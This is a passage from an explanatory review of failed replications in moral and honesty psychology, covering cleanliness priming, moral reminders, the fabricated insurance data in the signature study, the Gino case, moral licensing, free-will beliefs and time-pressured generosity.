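If 100 teams each ran the small version, about nine would get a significant result. The effect would be real, but if only those nine teams published, readers would see consistent results with an average effect four times too large, even if nobody had cheated.

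The word task's effect (d = 0.60) fell just short of significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.064). The paper instead reported p-rep, which *Psychological Science* used between 2005 and 2009, partly to soften the sharp cutoff at 0.05, according to Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 151)* (2018), a critical review on a statistics blog. The hand-washing result was significant (p = 0.008), but its 95% confidence interval ran from −1.47 to −0.22, so the data were compatible with anything from a very large effect to a small one.

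### The replications in Michigan

*Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) reports direct replications of both experiments at Michigan State University. Schnall supplied the materials and reviewed the plan, and the journal published the work as a registered report. The effect was d = −0.01 in the word task (208 participants) and d = 0.01 in the hand-washing task (126 participants). None of the six vignettes showed a significant difference in either experiment.

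The only known change to the procedure was that the sink was next to the staff room instead of inside it. This is unlikely to matter, because both groups in the original experiment sat in the room with the sink, so seeing it could not explain the difference between them.

Johnson and colleagues chose samples large enough to give at least 99% power to detect effects as large as the originals. If the true effect was 0.2, their power was only about 30% for the word task and 20% for hand-washing. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the published effect sizes but only weak evidence against a small effect. They concluded only that the effects were probably much smaller than the originals. Both original findings also failed to replicate by the "small telescopes" test.

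### Were the answers too close to the top of the scale?

Schnall (2014), in *Clean Data*, replied that the Michigan data could not have shown the effect because many participants had given the highest possible rating. Someone who already rates an act 9 out of 9 cannot go higher even if her judgement becomes harsher, which is called a ceiling effect. Averaged across the two experiments, 41% of answers from the Michigan control groups were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in the original control groups. Schnall suggested that students in the American Midwest might be more conservative than British students and therefore judge more harshly.

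She also compared vignettes and found that, in the original data, those with more top ratings tended to show smaller effects of cleanliness, as one would expect if the ceiling were hiding them. The Michigan data showed no such pattern, which she attributed to the high share of top ratings on almost every vignette.

The data count against this objection, though it is reasonable in principle. In their rejoinder, *Hunting for Artifacts*, Johnson and colleagues pointed out that women had judged the acts more harshly than men in both replications, with d = 0.41 and 0.69. A ceiling low enough to hide an effect of 0.60 should also have hidden a difference of 0.41. Yarkoni, a psychologist who was not involved in either study, adds in a blog post, *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, that the main outcome was each person's average over six vignettes, and that these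 averages were not bunched near the top. He also noticed a problem for the original study. The kitten vignette had the only significant result in Schnall's word task, even though 70% of the control group had given it the highest rating, a larger share than for any vignette in Michigan.

Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, criticized both sides' statistics. Schnall had measured each effect as the difference between the two group averages divided by their sum. For the same difference, that measure shrinks as ratings rise, even without a ceiling. A drop from 3 to 2 gives 1/5, or 0.20, while a drop from 9 to 8 gives 1/17, or 0.06. When Simonsohn used the plain difference instead, the relation between effects and top ratings disappeared. The replicators had tried to remove the ceiling by excluding everyone who gave a top rating, and still found no effect. But excluding so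 many answers lowers power sharply, so a null result was likely whether or not the effect was real.

Simonsohn then compared the full distributions of answers. In the original hand-washing experiment, the gap between the groups was largest for ratings from 4 to 6. About 60% of the answers in the Michigan replication fell in that range, below the ceiling of 7, and the groups did not differ there. He also fitted a Tobit model, which estimates what the ratings would have been if the scale had continued upwards. By this estimate, the effects in the replications were less than a twentieth of the original size. Schnall answered that the model depends on assumptions and that a null result with so many extreme scores remains inconclusive. She is right that the model depends on assumptions, but the comparison of the middle ratings does not use the model.

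Johnson and colleagues tested the suggestion about politics with another 736 students, who did the word task online. Of these students, 43% were liberal and 28% were conservative. Conservatives judged the acts slightly more harshly (r = 0.11), but the cleanliness words had no detectable effect (d = −0.05), and political views did not change that. Schnall did not accept the study as a direct replication, because no experimenter was present to check that participants concentrated on the word task.

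Schnall also objected that reviewers had approved the plan but had not seen the results before publication, and a ceiling effect shows up only in the results. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (Bressan, 2019) repeats the objection and argues more generally that replication data need inspection for problems nobody foresaw. That is a fair criticism of registered reports if inspection stops once the plan is approved. In this case, the data were public, and several people checked them for a ceiling effect.

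### Does the effect depend on effort?

Huang (2014), in *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, offered a different explanation. Priming is supposed to work outside awareness, so he argued that it would affect people who put little effort into the word task but not those who thought carefully about the words. Some of the Michigan students had earned extra credit, and he conjectured that they had tried harder than the students in Plymouth.

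His first experiment had 214 paid online participants. Overall, the cleanliness words had no significant effect (d = −0.17). They did have a significant effect (d = −0.41) among participants who finished faster than the median, whom he classed as making less effort. But the claim is about a difference between fast and slow participants, and the test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

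The second experiment was a better test because Huang randomly assigned 440 participants to instructions that encouraged either speed or care on the word task. The cleanliness words made judgements milder in the speed group (d = −0.29) and harsher, though not significantly, in the care group (d = 0.19). This time the difference between the groups was significant, and Huang reports the same pattern in a repetition with 436 people. But the two groups took about the same time to complete the survey, so it isn't clear that the instructions changed how hard people worked. If completion time is a poor measure of effort, as Huang suggests, the first experiment loses most of its value.

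Effort on a word task also cannot explain why hand-washing had no effect in Michigan. Even if Huang is right, the effect is about half the published size, appears only in some people and disappears when everyone's results are averaged. The table gives the overall results, not split by effort. The Bucknell study is an unpublished student project at Bucknell University that used different words.

| Experiment | Participants | d | 95% confidence interval |
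|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word task, original | 40 | −0.60 | −1.23 to 0.04 |
| Word task, Bucknell | 60 | −0.47 | −0.98 to 0.05 |
| Word task, Michigan laboratory | 208 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |
| Word task, Michigan online | 736 | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.10 |
| Word task, Huang's first experiment | 214 | −0.17 | −0.43 to 0.10 |
| Word task, Huang's second experiment | 440 | −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.15 |
| Hand-washing, original | 43 | −0.85 | −1.47 to −0.22 |
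| Hand-washing, Michigan | 126 | 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.36 |

The two smallest word-task studies gave the largest effects, as expected with small samples. The average of the four larger ones, weighted by sample size, is a d of about −0.06, with an interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.04. An earlier post by Replication Index (2014) similarly concluded that the effect probably exists but is between 0 and 0.2. An effect of 0.06 would move the average rating by less than a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale. Changing the act being judged makes a far larger difference. In the original control group, the average rating was 2.75 for diverting the trolley and 8.25 for the kitten. When collecting moral judgements to train an AI system, the choice of cases therefore matters much more than whether people have washed their hands.

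Counting successes and failures would hide most of this. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, an entry in the same online atlas that lists the chairman replications, records seven replications of the cleanliness study, of which three succeeded, three failed and one was mixed. The successes include Huang's paper, although neither of its experiments in the table shows a significant overall effect, and the Bucknell study, which had p = 0.08. Schnall gave a more favourable count of seven successful demonstrations in an account republished by SPSP, a society of social psychologists. The seven included her own two experiments, the Bucknell study and three unpublished studies by herself and a collaborator. Unpublished results can correct for publication bias only if researchers release the failures along with the successes.

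### Disgusting tastes and cold rooms

The cleanliness experiments extended the disgust research, so their failure does not show that disgust has no effect. But the disgust findings are also in doubt. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis covered published and unpublished experiments that had induced disgust unrelated to the act being judged. Disgust made judgements slightly harsher overall, but the effect disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Such corrections are uncertain because researchers have to infer missing studies from the pattern of the available ones. For instance, if small studies report larger effects than big ones, a likely reason is that small studies with null results went unpublished.

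A multi-lab replication avoids that guesswork because it includes every laboratory's result, whatever it is. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported that people who drank something bitter judged moral offences more harshly than people who drank something sweet or neutral. A group of laboratories later repeated the experiment, and their pooled results showed no reliable effect of the bitter drink.

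Research on temperature has a similar history. An earlier experiment found that people wearing a scarf with frozen water packs were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. In *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making*, Sudo, Nakashima and colleagues (2021) found a comparable effect of a cool room in the first of four experiments but no effect in the other three, and their combined data favoured no effect.

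The theory has also become hard to test because its supporters have predicted opposite results. In 2010, Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues reported that cleansing can make people judge others more harshly, perhaps because feeling clean makes them feel virtuous. If cleanliness can make judgements milder or harsher depending on conditions that researchers identify afterwards, almost any result will be consistent with the theory.

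Moral judgement may still depend partly on emotion. In all these experiments the disgust came from outside the case, such as from a film or a drink. Someone who reads about the kitten may feel disgusted by the act itself, and that feeling may contribute to her verdict or follow from it. The experiments do not distinguish these possibilities, because they leave the act unchanged. A philosopher who wants to dismiss judgements about purity as mere disgust therefore needs evidence about disgust at the act, and an argument that such disgust is a poor guide to whether the act is wrong.

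## Moral reminders, signatures and fabricated data in honesty research

The experiments on cleanliness and disgust measured how people judge wrongdoing, while research on honesty measures whether people lie when they would gain from it. Its findings therefore looked directly useful to anyone who designs tax forms or insurance claim forms. Two famous findings were that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments and that they fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. Researchers who repeated the laboratory experiments found neither effect. The largest study of signatures was also later found to use fabricated data, a problem that a larger sample or a stricter significance test would not have caught.

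### The matrix task and the Ten Commandments

A common laboratory test of cheating uses a page of number puzzles. Each puzzle is a small grid, or matrix, of numbers such as 4.81 and 5.19, and participants look for the two that add up to exactly 10. The researchers pay for each solved matrix and set a time limit too short for most people to finish. Some participants mark their own work and keep or discard the sheet, so they can report any score they like. The researchers check the sheets of another group and treat any excess in the first group's average score as cheating, so they can measure how much a group cheated without having to catch anyone.

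Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely used the task in a 2008 paper to support their theory of self-concept maintenance. The theory holds that many people will cheat for gain, but only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest. If so, a reminder of moral standards should reduce cheating by making it harder to excuse. In their first experiment, students recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school, then did the matrix task. Collins notes in *Does a moral reminder decrease cheating?* that two randomly selected students received $10 per correct matrix, and that people took their answers with them. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 1.45 fewer matrices than those who had recalled books (d = 0.48).

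This is a context-based effect, because the preceding task changed while the temptation stayed the same. Bruno Verschuere and Ewout Meijer led a multi-lab replication, published as a registered report. Its main analysis included 4,674 participants in 19 laboratories (Medical Xpress, 2018). According to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, people who had recalled the Commandments reported solving 0.11 more matrices than those who had recalled books. The difference was tiny (d = −0.04) and in the opposite direction from the original.

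The 95% confidence interval, which FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People* also records, ran from 0.09 fewer matrices to 0.31 more. Even if the reminder did lower the average score by 0.09 matrices, that would be about a sixteenth of the published effect. The Michigan replications of the cleanliness study could not rule out a small effect, but this one nearly does, at least for this reminder and task.

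The replication tested only part of the 2008 paper. In an undated essay on his website, *The Surprisingly Low Price of Treason*, Ariely still presents two other results from this research as sound: people cheat only a little when they could cheat a lot, and higher payments do not make them cheat more. The failure to replicate the reminder's effect does not refute either result. But in 2024 the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which published the paper, added an expression of concern about its replicability, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Such a notice warns readers of doubts about a paper without withdrawing it.

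### Signing before or after

In 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman applied a similar idea to paperwork. People usually sign a declaration of honesty at the end of a form, when they have already lied or told the truth. Shu and her co-authors argued that signing first would remind people of ethics before they filled in the form. Their paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported two laboratory studies and a field study.

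Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023) describe the first laboratory study in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*. The 101 participants received $1 for each of 20 puzzles they said they had solved. They threw away their worksheets before reporting a score, but a hidden identifier on each sheet let the researchers later compare the true score with the claimed one. Participants then filled in a mock tax form with their earnings and travel costs, and signed at the top, at the bottom or not at all. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their puzzle score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Average travel claims in the two groups were $9.62 and $5.27, respectively.

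The field study involved 13,488 policies at a car insurance company. Customers reported the current odometer readings of up to four cars and had a reason to understate them, because higher mileage means a higher premium. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%), which the researchers interpreted as greater honesty.

The advice to move the signature line was easy to follow, and it spread. A 2016 report by the Obama administration's Social and Behavioral Sciences Team mentioned the paper's method as a way to encourage honesty on tax forms, according to Big Think's *A study on “honesty pledges” became famous. Its data was fake*. The first large set of replications was published four years later.

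### The original authors fail to repeat their result

Ariella Kristal, Ashley Whillans and all five original authors ran those replications. Their 2020 paper, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported one direct replication and five conceptual ones, none of which reproduced the laboratory findings. Because the original authors took part, the failures were hard to blame on hostile or careless replicators.

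Kristal and her co-authors did not repeat the insurance study, but they noticed something odd in the odometer readings the company already held for each car from long before the experiment. The two groups' average readings differed by about 15,000 miles, six times the difference the signature had supposedly caused. Random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. If the readings had a standard deviation of 50,000 miles, for instance, the averages of two groups of this size would typically differ by less than 1,000 miles.

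They suggested that the random assignment had failed or had never happened, which would have been an error. If the company had sent the two forms to different kinds of customer, the comparison would be worthless even though every reading was genuine. By Bazerman's account in The Duke Chronicle (2021), *PNAS* then raised the question of retraction, which he and Shu favoured and the other three opposed. The 2020 team also posted the original data file publicly online.

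### Mileages, round numbers and two fonts

A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a much bigger problem. They published their evidence in August 2021 on Data Colada, a blog run by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons. The file contained an earlier and a later reading for each car, and the 2012 paper used the difference between them, the miles driven, as its outcome.

Most people drive a moderate distance, while a few drive very little or a great deal, so a chart of miles driven should have a hump. In this file, the chart was flat from 0 to 50,000 miles. An even spread of 13,488 cars over that range would put about 135 in each 500-mile band. For the first car on each policy, the file had 115 in the lowest band, 136 between 5,000 and 5,500 miles, and 126 in the highest band. No car had gone further than 50,000 miles, although the time between readings varied by customer. A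 spreadsheet function that picks random whole numbers between 0 and 50,000 would produce this pattern.

The last digits also suggested that the data were fabricated. People who write down a mileage often round it to something like 17,500, and many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. The later readings ended in round numbers no more often than chance would produce. For genuine readings to show this pattern, thousands of customers would have had to copy every digit from their odometers.

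The earlier readings for the first car also appeared in two fonts, with 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. The Calibri numbers were often round and the Cambria numbers were not. Customers in one font also had close matches in the other. For each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars, there was a Cambria customer whose earlier readings were higher by less than 1,000 miles on all four. Data Colada ran a million simulations designed to make the two halves as alike as possible, and none produced halves as similar as those in the file.

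Data Colada inferred that someone had copied the Calibri rows, added a random number up to 1,000 to each earlier reading to disguise the copies, and then created every later reading by adding a random number up to 50,000. An invented example shows how one customer would become two:

| Row | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, in Calibri | 42,000 | 42,000 + 18,317 = 60,317 |
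| Copy, in Cambria | 42,000 + 613 = 42,613 | 42,613 + 41,313 = 83,926 |

Anyone can check these patterns in the posted file. Tsur (2021) did so within days in *Replicating a fraud detection analysis* and found the same cut-off at 50,000 miles for all the cars.

The analysis does not explain the 2,400-mile difference between the two forms. If someone had added random numbers to every row without regard to the form, the groups would typically have differed by only about 250 miles. Somebody must have linked the mileages to the forms, but Data Colada could not determine how.

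One of the authors said in a statement, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the analysis had completely convinced him and that he and two colleagues had asked *PNAS* on 22 July 2021 to retract the paper. The journal did so in September.

### What Dan Ariely has said

Data Colada wrote that the data alone could not identify who fabricated them. Ariely said he was the only author in contact with the insurer, so Data Colada listed three possibilities: Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the insurer. The spreadsheet's file properties list Ariely as its creator, but they do not establish who produced the numbers. He emailed a version to Mazar in February 2011.

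Ariely denies fabricating anything. According to Poets&Quants' *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely of Tampering With Data* (2026), he says he passed on the file he received from the insurer and had no part in gathering or entering the records. The insurer, The Hartford, contradicts this, telling NPR in *Did two honesty researchers fabricate their data?* that someone altered the data after the company gave them to Ariely and before publication. Both parties have an interest in blaming someone else, and no public finding has settled who altered the data.

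Duke University, where Ariely works, investigated for almost three years. In *About the investigation of my work*, Ariely (2024) writes that the committee found no evidence that he had falsified data or knowingly used falsified data, but found that he should have done more to keep faulty data out of the 2012 paper. Duke approved the statement for posting, but Poets&Quants reports that the university has repeatedly declined to confirm or detail the findings, so the public knows the outcome only through Ariely's account.

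### The case of Francesca Gino

The allegations against Gino, then a professor at Harvard Business School, concern other data. In 2021, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson gave the school a report on four studies she had co-authored, including the puzzle experiment in the same 2012 paper. They published their evidence on that experiment in June 2023.

Someone had sorted the spreadsheet by experimental group and then by participant number, but eight rows were duplicated or out of sequence. All eight were among the most extreme in their groups, and all favoured the hypothesis. Excel files also keep a hidden record of the order in which the program calculates formulas, and a row keeps its place in that record when someone moves it. Simonsohn and colleagues inferred from the record that participant 7, listed among those who signed at the bottom, had once been between participants 3 and 10 in the group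 that did not sign. They concluded that someone had moved rows by hand to manufacture the result. However, one row had moved only within its own group, which would not affect the result, and they acknowledged that they might not fully understand that part of the record.

They wrote that Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data, and, contrary to their usual policy, they did not ask her for comment before publishing. Harvard had sent Bazerman a document containing what he called "compelling evidence" that the same data had been altered. He told *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that he had no part in the alterations (quoted in UCLA Faculty Association, 2023).

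Harvard's investigators compared the published data with Gino's records and found discrepancies in three further papers, which journals retracted in 2023. Gino has consistently denied misconduct. According to Science's *Results of Harvard internal investigation*, she suggested, among other explanations, that she or her research assistants might have made errors. Harvard placed her on leave and revoked her tenure in 2025.

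Gino had sued Harvard in August 2023. On 2 November 2026, a federal judge, Myong Joun, ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims without a trial. Chen (2026), in *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*, reports that he considered whether a reasonable jury could find that Harvard had acted dishonestly, without a reasonable basis or against its own procedures. Joun wrote that Harvard's decision had a substantial basis in the evidence available at the time. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that he also stressed that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed research misconduct.

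Later that month Gino asked Joun to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports her arguments that the judge used the wrong legal standard and that three of the papers fell outside the six-year limit Harvard generally applies to such allegations. For the fourth paper, from 2020, she says Harvard relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts rejected. The court had not entered a final judgment by the end of November 2026. Harvard's defamation counterclaim, which alleges that Gino gave the university a falsified dataset in her defence, was still pending, as was its request for sanctions over alleged destruction of evidence.

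### What repetition can reveal, and what needs the raw data

A false finding can come from chance combined with selective reporting, from honest error, or from fabrication, and any of these can lead to the same failed replication. The 2020 team knew that signing first had failed in six new studies and that the insurance data had a strange baseline, but they still suspected an error in random assignment. Only a close look at the individual mileages pointed to fabrication.

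| Source of the false finding | What a direct replication can show | What the raw data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and selective reporting | The effect shrinks or disappears | Outcomes or participants that the paper left out, if the file includes them |
| Error | The effect disappears or reverses, unless the new team repeats the mistake | The mistake itself, if it left a trace |
| Fabrication | The effect disappears, if the claim is false | Patterns that real measurements would not produce, if the fabricator was careless |

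At one stage, the insurance file may have contained a simple error. When Mazar first analysed it, the effect ran in the wrong direction. Ariely told her that he had accidentally swapped the two conditions while relabelling them, and she switched them back. Such a mistake can reverse a conclusion without any intent to deceive, and someone who sees only the published averages cannot detect it.

Replication also cannot catch fabricated data that support a true claim. If someone had invented the answers in Knobe's study of the chairman, every later team would still have found the effect, and their results would have made the invented data look sound. Checking raw data can also miss fabrication, because a careful fabricator could add rounding and a realistic hump-shaped distribution to the mileages. Even when the signs of tampering are clear, identifying the person responsible takes other evidence,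 such as emails or the original survey records. Simonsohn and colleagues said the original survey files for three of the studies in their report to Harvard could prove their suspicions right or wrong.

A case from 2026 shows how replication and checks of the original data can work together. In July, Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin published a failed replication of a 2002 experiment on deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. Simine Vazire, the editor of *Psychological Science*, told Retraction Watch that the replication alone "wasn't a basis for considering retraction or investigation". Data Colada then examined the original data and found duplicated values, an implausibly large effect, and almost no correlation between measures that should have been related. Wertenbroch found the evidence of tampering convincing and asked for a retraction, which the journal issued on 2 September. Ariely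 said in a video that the data "cannot be trusted" and that he was not sure how it had happened.

The usual ways of judging a study from its published report also fail when the data are fabricated. The formula for the share of significant results that are true works only if researchers really made the measurements. The insurance study covered more than 13,000 policies in a real-world setting, and two laboratory studies agreed with it. A reader who ranked the three studies by statistical power would have trusted the fabricated one most, and a meta-analysis that weighted them by sample size would have given it over 130 times the weight of the puzzle experiment.

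These cases cannot show how common fabrication is, because investigators can only examine the data they can get. The 2012 file was available only because the replication team chose to post it. The data on deadlines were available because Hyndman had asked Ariely for them in 2006 and kept them. Data Colada proposes that journals require authors to post their raw data, as many leading economics journals already do.

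## Moral licensing, belief in free will and fast generosity

The Ten Commandments and signature studies tested whether something people did could change their conduct shortly afterward. Three other well-known claims are similar: that a good deed makes a later bad one more likely, that reading arguments against free will makes people cheat, and that people share more when they have to decide quickly. All three resemble the context-based effects that replicated poorly in Cova and colleagues' sample.

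### Does a good deed excuse a bad one?

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something questionable afterwards. Psychologists describe two ways this could work. A good deed could act as a moral credit that offsets a later misdeed, though the misdeed still counts as wrong. Or it could act as a moral credential that changes how the later act looks. For example, a manager who has just hired a Black applicant may feel that nobody could attribute his next decision to racism.

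Benoît Monin and Dale Miller tested credentials on Princeton students in a 2001 paper. In their second experiment, each student chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The strongest applicant had the best grades and a degree from the most prestigious college. This applicant was a white woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a white man for a control group. The other four were always white men. Most students chose the strongest applicant, so many in the first two groups gained a credential simply by picking the best candidate.

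The students then read one of two cases. In one, they imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building contractors, and said whether a man or a woman would suit the job better. In the other, they imagined being the police chief of an all-white town where a Black officer had resigned over hostile working conditions, and said whether a white or a Black officer would suit the job better. Students who had seen a woman or a Black man as the star leaned more towards men or white officers than the control group did (d = 0.44).

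Hundreds of articles on licensing followed, and the early meta-analyses supported it. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that average effects ranged from 0.18 to 0.32 before any correction for publication bias. But the typical study was small, with about 131 participants for each effect. Split into two equal groups, a study of that size has about a 45% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.32, and less than a 20% chance of detecting one of 0.18.

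Corrections for publication bias gave conflicting estimates. A selection model gave an effect of 0.18. This method estimates how much less likely null results were to be published and adjusts the average accordingly. PET-PEESE, which uses the way effects change as studies become more precise to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, gave an effect of −0.05.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment online as a registered report. After exclusions, they had 932 American participants in six groups. Four groups followed the original design, and the other two received a credential from a different domain, such as hiring a Black man before the question about gender. The table compares the results, with a positive d indicating licensing.

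| Evidence | d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original experiment, both cases combined | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Replication, police case | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.30 |
| Replication, cement company case | −0.38 | −0.61 to −0.14 |
| Meta-analysis, selection model | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.29 |
| Meta-analysis, PET-PEESE | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |

In the police case, the credential made no detectable difference, but the interval still includes the selection model's estimate of 0.18. An experiment with about 150 people in each group would detect an effect that small only about a third of the time. In the cement company case, the effect reversed. People who had seen a woman as the star expressed less preference for men than the control group did. Psychologists call this pattern, in which one good act leads to another, moral consistency.

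Xiao and colleagues' control group favoured men and white officers more strongly than the original control group had. This counts against one possible defence of licensing, that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001 and have fewer awkward preferences left to express. Another defence is that the participants were alone at their computers, and an earlier meta-analysis had found larger licensing effects when someone was watching. That might explain a null result, but it does not easily explain why the effect vanished in one case and reversed in the other.

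A reviewer of the replication suggested a better explanation. Students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex, while people today may suspect they are choosing her because of it. Since positive discrimination is controversial, they might insist that sex should not matter. If so, the task no longer provides the credential it was designed to. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this idea.

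Monin and Miller's first experiment has a slightly better record. Men who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements later expressed a stronger preference for a man in the cement company case (d = 0.87), while women showed almost no effect. A large multi-site replication found an effect of 0.14 that was similar for both sexes. In other tests, participants did not donate less after writing positively about themselves, or cheat more after consuming green products. Hertz, Jia and Francis (2023), in *Moral judgement and decision-making*, describe a preregistered study in which turning down a small bribe did not make people more likely to accept a larger one. As of 2026, the evidence is compatible with a small licensing effect in some settings, but it is not enough to reliably predict which settings those are or whether the effect will reverse.

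### Does doubting free will make people cheat?

In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported two experiments on the effects of reading that free will is an illusion. In one, participants read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that argued against free will or a passage from the same book that did not mention it. In the other, they read and thought about a series of statements for or against free will. In both experiments, those who read the arguments against free will believed in it less and cheated more on a test.

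The result seemed to matter well beyond the laboratory, because popular books and articles were making the same arguments as Crick. Vohs and Schooler warned that doubting free will might "provide the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes". Other researchers reported that reading texts like Crick's also made people more aggressive, more prejudiced and less helpful. But when the Open Science Collaboration repeated one of the cheating experiments, it found no significant effect, and several other teams also had trouble replicating the findings.

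A failure of this kind could mean that the text didn't change anyone's beliefs, or that it changed them without affecting conduct. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), which Schooler co-authored, examined these possibilities separately in a meta-analysis of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. It measured effects with Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples.

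| Outcome | Experiments | Average g | Published only | Unpublished only | Corrected for small-study bias |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0 |

The effect on belief is real but modest. It appears in the unpublished experiments and remains after the correction. It was larger when participants had to summarize the arguments immediately, and smaller when researchers waited until the end of the session to measure belief. The texts also weakened belief in dualism, the view that mind and body are separate.

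The effect on conduct is much less secure. For antisocial behaviour, the average of 0.33 came mostly from small studies, while the larger ones tended to find nothing. Genschow and colleagues measured this by fitting a line:

expected effect = corrected effect + slope × standard error

For antisocial behaviour, the slope of effect size against standard error was about 3. A study with 20 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for one with 200. The line therefore predicts an effect about 0.65 larger in the small study, which is twice the average effect in the whole literature. At a standard error of zero, the line predicts no effect.

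For cheating itself, the uncorrected average effect of 0.39 was not significant either (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.91). Genschow and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is unreliable with only eight experiments, so the zero in the last column of the table is not a precise estimate. They also checked whether cheating increased when the text had clearly changed people's beliefs. It seemed to, as the average effect was 0.94 in the three experiments that had confirmed the change and 0.02 in the other five. But three of the four results behind the 0.94 average came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper, so this comparison largely repeats the original finding.

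Genschow and colleagues offer several reasons why these experiments could have missed an effect on conduct. Laboratories may have differed in how well they engaged their participants. One short text is a weak treatment, and years of exposure to the same message might do more. People may also hold firm views about cheating that don't depend on what they think about free will.

The weakness of the treatment matters because if the text shifts belief by 0.29, any effect on conduct is probably smaller. Earlier research on behaviour change suggests that interventions affect behaviour about half as much as intentions, which would imply an effect of about 0.15 here. Detecting that with a power of 0.8 takes about 700 people in each group, and the experiments in the meta-analysis averaged fewer than 100, so they cannot rule out a small effect on cheating. But an effect as large as those in the original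 experiments was never very plausible, because it would have been about three times the typical effect on the belief that supposedly caused it.

As of 2026, the evidence still supports the claim that a short text can make people somewhat more doubtful about free will, at least for a while. Nobody has shown convincingly that this makes them cheat. Belief in free will correlates with some moral attitudes, such as support for retributive punishment, but the correlation could arise from religion or politics, so it does not show that changing the belief would change the attitude.

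### Do people share more when they decide quickly?

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) and proposed that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them selfish. Their theory, later called the social heuristics hypothesis, is that many people cooperate by habit because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life. It does not benefit them in an anonymous game played only once, and a player who stops to think will notice this.

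In the replication's version of the public goods game, four players each receive $4 and decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among the players, so a player who contributes a dollar gets only 50 cents back. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others contribute everything, she ends up with $10 and they each get $6.

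In the seventh study, Rand and his co-authors told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10 seconds. They excluded everyone who missed the time limit or failed to wait. Among those who remained, the hurried students gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points and no longer significant (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 19.0).

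Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated this study in 21 laboratories in 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the materials and advised on the protocol. The main analysis included everyone, whether or not they had kept to the time limit, and found essentially no effect, with people under time pressure giving 0.4 points less (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9). But 66% of the people under time pressure had taken longer than 10 seconds. When Bouwmeester and colleagues removed everyone who had broken the time rule, as the original analysis had done, hurried participants gave 10.4 points more.

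### How leaving people out can create an effect

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but they may not stay alike if researchers remove people for something they did after the treatment began.

Suppose half of all players are quick by temperament and give 70% of their money, while the other half are slow and give 50%. If a time limit changes nobody's generosity, a group told to hurry and a group told to wait will both average 60%. But if researchers exclude everyone who missed the time limit, only quick players remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 70%. The other group still averages 60%, because both quick and slow players can wait. The exclusions alone have created a difference of 10 percentage points.

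The actual results look much like this. Adding up the figures that Bouwmeester and colleagues give for the 21 laboratories, without the weighting they used in their meta-analysis, produces these average contributions:

| Instruction | Decided in under 10 seconds | Took longer | Everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decide quickly | 69% (618 people) | 56% (1,186 people) | 61% (1,804 people) |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 72% (134 people) | 61% (1,658 people) | 62% (1,792 people) |

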